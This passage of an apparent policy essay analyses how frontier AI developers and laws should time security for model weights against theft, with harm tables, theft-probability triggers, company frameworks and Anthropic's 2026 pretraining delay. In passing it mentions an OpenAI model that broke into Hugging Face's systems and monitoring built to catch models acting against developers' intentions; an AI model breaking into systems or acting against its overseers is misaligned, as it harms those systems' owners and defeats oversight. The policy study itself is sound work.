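- Once N+1 is running, the thief causes $100 million of harm a month, or $40 million a month after defenders are ready.
- Defenders need three months with N+1 to get ready. Without it, they do not get ready that year.
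- If the developer releases N+1 immediately, its safeguards are unfinished and other people's misuse costs $50 million a month, falling to $20 million once defenders are ready.
- If the developer spends six months on safeguards before the release, that misuse costs $5 million a month.

If the developer releases N+1 now and the thief can already run it, the total harm is 3 × (100 + 50) + 9 × (40 + 20) = $990 million.

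| Choice | Thief can run N+1 now | Thief can run N+1 only after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold N+1 all year | $1,200 million | $600 million |
| Release N+1 now | $990 million | $570 million |
| Give N+1 to defenders now and release it after six months | $690 million | $270 million |
| Stop to secure the systems | At once, to protect N+2 | At once, and also to stop the thief returning for the inference code |
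| Speed up N+2 | After securing the systems, though too late to prevent the first attacks | After securing the systems, and perhaps in time to help defenders |
| Tell the government | At once | At once |
| Tell the public | Within days, so that people can watch for attacks | When the main fixes are ready |

On these assumptions, giving N+1 to defenders first does the least harm in both cases, so the developer could start before knowing how quickly the thief would get the stolen model running. A state that can enlist an AI company would probably need two months at most, which is closer to the first case.

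Releasing N+1 immediately is clearly better than withholding it only if the thief can already use it. If the thief needs six months, the two options cost almost the same. If the release then helped the thief get started two months sooner, the cost of releasing would rise to $650 million, more than the cost of withholding.

The result for withholding depends heavily on the assumption that defenders cannot prepare without N+1. If they could get ready in six months with public models, withholding would cost $840 million in the first case and $240 million in the second. Withholding would be slightly better than early access for defenders when the thief was slow, because it would prevent misuse by the developer's own customers. Before a theft, a developer could therefore usefully have a team search for flaws using only N, then check how many of the flaws found by N+1 the team also found.

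## Whether security duties should begin at training or at release

None of these responses takes N+1 away from the thief, so strong security before the theft matters more. A developer could delay the most expensive protections until release, or install them before training produces anything worth stealing. In January 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, argued for the earlier option.

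### METR's argument

METR was criticising safety policies that concentrate on tests shortly before release. Its argument has five steps:

1. Such tests suit products like cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them.
2. A powerful model can endanger everyone else before its release, because somebody may steal it and use it to do harm.
3. The theft can happen as soon as the weights exist, even if nobody is using them.
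4. Tests and protection that begin at release come too late to prevent it.
5. Stopping the use of a model does not solve the problem, because the developer still has the weights.

METR concludes that developers should secure their weights before developing more powerful models, and should not build models for which their protections are inadequate. It still wants tests before release, since these can prevent misuse by customers.

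The fifth step does not hold if the developer deletes every copy of the model. Deleting a helpful-only variant would lose the developer little money, but N+1 itself may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which have to be secure long before anyone uses them. The comparison works well for storage, since a stored virus, like an unreleased model, is worth stealing. But a laboratory usually knows which virus it has, whereas N+1's developer cannot be sure what the model will be able to do until it has trained it. The practical difficulty is therefore finding a signal of the model's capabilities that is early and reliable enough.

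### Six possible triggers

In the earlier example, N+1's developer finishes pretraining on 1 January, finishes post-training on 1 July and releases the model the following 1 January. We also assume that the developer settled its training plan the September before pretraining ended, first tests for dangerous skills on 1 April, and gives staff access on 1 August.

Stronger security takes three months to install after the trigger. Until it is in place, the chance of theft is 3% a month, and afterwards it is 0.5%. The table counts from the end of pretraining, when N+1 first becomes worth stealing to a well-funded rival.

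| Trigger | Date | Chance of theft before release | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | 1 September | 5.8% | A huge run that produces a mediocre model | A strong model trained efficiently |
| Forecast capability | 1 September | 5.8% | A forecast that is too high | A skill that nobody expected |
| Tests during training | 1 April | 19.2% | A model that does well in tests but not in real use | A skill that the testers failed to bring out |
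| End of training | 1 July | 25.1% | Any weak model | A base model or late checkpoint stolen earlier |
| Internal deployment | 1 August | 27.0% | A model that staff use only for emails | A dangerous variant that staff never use for ordinary work |
| Public release | 1 January | 30.6% | A public model no better than open ones | Any model that the developer never releases |

Most of the benefit comes from acting before the base model exists. Moving the trigger for security duties from release to the end of training lowers the risk by only 5.5 percentage points, because the developer needs another three months to install the protections. If it could install them immediately, the risk would be 19.2% with a trigger at the end of training and 12.8% with a trigger on the date of the first tests.

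Planned compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer has to reserve the chips in advance. N+1's pretraining takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. But Magic reported methods that needed about one-fiftieth of the computation. With methods that efficient, a developer could pretrain an equally good model with 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below even the European threshold of 10²⁵.

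Forecasts can take such efficiency into account, but they are sometimes badly wrong. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Forecasting worked better for Anthropic in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model before it had proof they would be needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that when that model, Claude Opus 4, was ready for launch, the company still had not determined whether it had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Dangerous abilities take longer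 to assess as models approach the threshold. If Anthropic had waited for a clear test result before preparing, it would have had to launch Opus 4 with the old protections or hold it back for an unknown time.

A forecast that the next generation of models would be dangerous would have been reasonable for Claude Opus 4 but a false alarm for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 launched at the same time, but it improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

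### How many false alarms are worth accepting

A false alarm wastes money and research time, while a miss could cost the developer N+1. Suppose that installing the protections in time for the end of pretraining, instead of after the first tests, costs an extra $100 million. Suppose also that the theft of a dangerous N+1 would do $5 billion of harm, and the theft of a harmless one would do none. If *p* is the chance that N+1 turns out to be dangerous, the early start is worthwhile when:

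*p* × (0.192 − 0.058) × $5,000 million > $100 million

This is true whenever *p* is above about 15%. A developer training a model meant to surpass Astra or Mythos 5 could hardly estimate *p* to be lower than that. For a model that could do at most $500 million of harm, starting early would cost more than it saved, even if the developer was certain of the danger. A rule that covered every training run would therefore waste a lot of money on small models.

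Developers can also correct a false alarm more easily than a miss. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to its older protections if further tests showed that it did not need the new ones. A developer that discovers on 1 April that N+1 is dangerous can protect it from then on, but cannot undo a theft in February. It makes sense to base the starting level of security on planned compute and forecasts, then raise or relax it based on tests.

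### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to bar the company from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. With Opus 4, Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which were meant to stop thieves who did not work for states and included limits on outgoing data and two-person approval.

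The company weakened that commitment in stages. In May 2025, the month it launched Opus 4, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning is fair for a released model, but it does not apply to N+1 before release, when outsiders have no account through which to try a jailbreak.

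A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software |
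| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research into security, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4 |

Anthropic recommends SL4 for developers of the most dangerous models, which means they should be able to resist most attacks by states, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself. It writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped to meet a high standard while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

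The policy contains two firmer promises about delay, both for models that cross the research threshold. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut back on security. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

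The new policy covers internal models mainly in its reporting rules. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses much greater risks, from automated research or from acting against its developers' intentions, than any model it has already analysed. If N+1 met this condition, the public would learn about the risks while the model was still internal. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself decides that the condition is met, and a base model that nobody has deployed would not count. The new policy would require the developer to describe the security it had, whereas the old one would have required adequate security before it trained a dangerous N+1.

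### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI ties its duties to two levels of capability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and a Critical model could open new ones. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of an April 2025 revision, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the rule for Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans", so it would cover N+1 even if the developer never meant to sell it.

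That wording comes close to what METR asked for, but it depends on someone recognising a Critical model in time. Astra, the first model to receive the rating, was already in internal use when OpenAI announced that it might be Critical. The rule on development would not apply to N+1 if it reached only the High level.

In an earlier beta version of the framework, OpenAI promised to tailor its security to any model whose risk was high or critical before mitigation, to prevent exfiltration. Basing the duty on risk before mitigation was sensible, because safeguards against misuse do little to stop a thief. The promise also covered models one risk level below those covered by the present rule on development.

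OpenAI is changing its rules again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which it said dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. It still used the existing thresholds when it rated Astra on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this an aim it is working towards. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

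In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews give the company several chances to catch a dangerous model before public release. The research stage matters most for theft, however, because the next model's weights exist before the first review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves the company some freedom over timing, stating that risk assessment "may" take place during development as well as after deployment.

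In January 2025, METR grouped Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with OpenAI's among policies that focused on testing before deployment. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, so this description may be out of date.

### How the law treats internal models

California's SB 53 bases duties on planned compute. It covers a company once it begins training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so N+1's developer is covered from the first day of pretraining. A covered company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.

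This trigger comes early, but it requires only disclosure, not any particular level of security. A developer that published a plan to protect N+1 at SL2, and then did so, would apparently comply. The report that SB 53 requires on each new model is due only when the developer deploys it, and internal use does not count as deployment. From January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Neither law normally requires developers to report a theft until somebody is hurt.

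The European Union goes further on security. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ calculations in training. Developers that sign the code of practice promise to protect a model adequately against theft until they delete or publish its weights. The promise does not cover models less capable than one with public weights, which excludes some models that pass the threshold but don't need the protection. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer that anyone may freely adapt, draws mainly on this part of the code.

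The weakness of the European rules is their scope, since the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the market. Its introductory text suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is excluded, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The developer of N+1, which writes code for the next training run, could argue that this work is internal, but a regulator could reply that the next model will be a product. Whether the Act applies is easier to decide for a model awaiting release than for one like Model 2, which Anthropic never meant to sell.

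Kwon and Casper describe this kind of ambiguity as one of three gaps in the rules for internal deployment. The other two are that regulators assess a model at a single moment, although it keeps changing, and that regulators know much less than the companies. These gaps are a further reason not to make internal deployment the only trigger. A regulator could check a large training run against records of chips and electricity, but it would have to rely on the developer to say when staff started using the model.

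Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law whose duties would begin before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends legislation built on five principles, including risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to assess security and other risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants auditors to test the protection of model weights with simulated cyberattacks. Such a test would reveal more than a published framework because it could find a forgotten checkpoint.

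### Stronger security for the riskiest internal models

Instead of choosing one date for every model, a developer could vary the default level of security by risk, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, with at least SL4 for the riskiest internal models. N+1's developer might apply the idea like this:

| Model | Default security | When the developer could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| N+1's base model and later checkpoints | SL4, from the start of pretraining | If tests on fully trained versions show no dangerous skill |
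| Helpful-only N+1, and versions trained on weapons or hacking data | SL4, with access for a few named researchers | Never, but the developer deletes them after each round of tests |
| Helpful-only N | The same as for N's own weights, with fewer users | When open models are equally capable |
| Small models that detect misuse | SL2 | No need |

A high default reverses the usual burden of proof, so an untested checkpoint gets protection without anyone having to show that it is dangerous. It is also less burdensome than protecting everything at SL4, since researchers could still use small models freely.

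The difficulty is that a lightly altered copy of N+1 is almost as valuable as N+1. Suppose the developer keeps two copies on systems with a 0.5% monthly chance of theft, and a researcher keeps a third on a system where the chance is 3%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy in a month is:

1 − (0.995² × 0.97) = 4.0%

Three quarters of this comes from the researcher's copy. The level of security should therefore depend on the weights a file contains, regardless of which project made it. Somebody also has to keep a complete list of the files, which is hard when researchers make new ones every day.

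### What early security costs

People who object to early duties are right that strong security slows research. OpenAI's new monitoring gives an idea of how much. Its classifiers check every token a model produces and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this takes about 20% more computing power, so a 100-day run would take 120 days on the same chips. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, the predecessor of Astra. The company built it to catch misbehaving models, not thieves. Protecting the weights would add other delays, such as waiting for a colleague to approve a copy.

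A developer that bears these costs alone may fall behind. Anthropic gives this reason in its policy for not promising SL4. The worry is reasonable because customers cannot see how well a company protects a model they have never used. But the argument is stronger against pausing development than against securing weights. Pausing lets rivals catch up gradually, while the theft of N+1 could give a rival the developer's whole lead within weeks. Strong security protects that lead, which offsets part of its cost. The offset is smaller where a theft would mainly harm the public, because the developer does not bear that harm. This is the best argument for a legal duty that applies to every developer at once.

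Anthropic's policy also suggests that a shared duty could reduce the burden of security. Developers in a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as possible thieves, so they would need to defend only against the strongest attackers outside it. American companies would then need less protection from one another, but they would still have to defend against hostile states.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

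On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the time was mainly for improving the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. This follows METR's advice more closely than any other measure developers have announced, because the work happens before the new weights exist.

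*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety work. According to Deutscher, it is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This could close some of the routes through suppliers that intruders used in 2026, although new code has flaws of its own. OpenAI's leaders wrote a few hours later that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

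Some readers doubted that the delay meant much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, the company already has new weights to protect. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic's new investors might dislike a delay, but they would dislike a theft more. The company had sold shares to the public for the first time 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

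People also disagree about how much the delay sets back AI development. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites models built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but he presents the figure as a weakness of the measure because he wants a much longer slowdown.

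The less a delay sets the developer back, the less it has to reduce the chance of theft to be worthwhile for security. In the earlier example, a rival gains 5 points a month through its own research, and N+1 gives its developer a 30-point lead. If a six-week delay sets the developer back the full six weeks, the lead shrinks by 7.5 points, so the delay protects the lead only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 25 percentage points. If the delay sets the developer back only three days, the lead shrinks by 0.5 points, and a reduction of 1.7 percentage points is enough.

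If the work done in those six weeks cuts the monthly chance of theft from 3% to 2%, the risk over 12 months would fall from 30.6% to 21.5%, or by about 9 percentage points. If only the lead matters, that reduction would easily justify a three-day delay but not a six-week one. The harm that a thief could do to other people might still justify the longer delay. If Anthropic waits until January without improving its security, it will face the same risk six weeks later.

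As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group expects the longer wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait throughout to delay it by about two weeks.

A thief would ignore a waiting period imposed on the model's developer. A capable AI company that had both the weights and the inference code might have N+1 doing research within two weeks, 76 days before a 90-day wait ended. A law that required such a wait would also need to require strong protection for the weights, starting before the wait begins.
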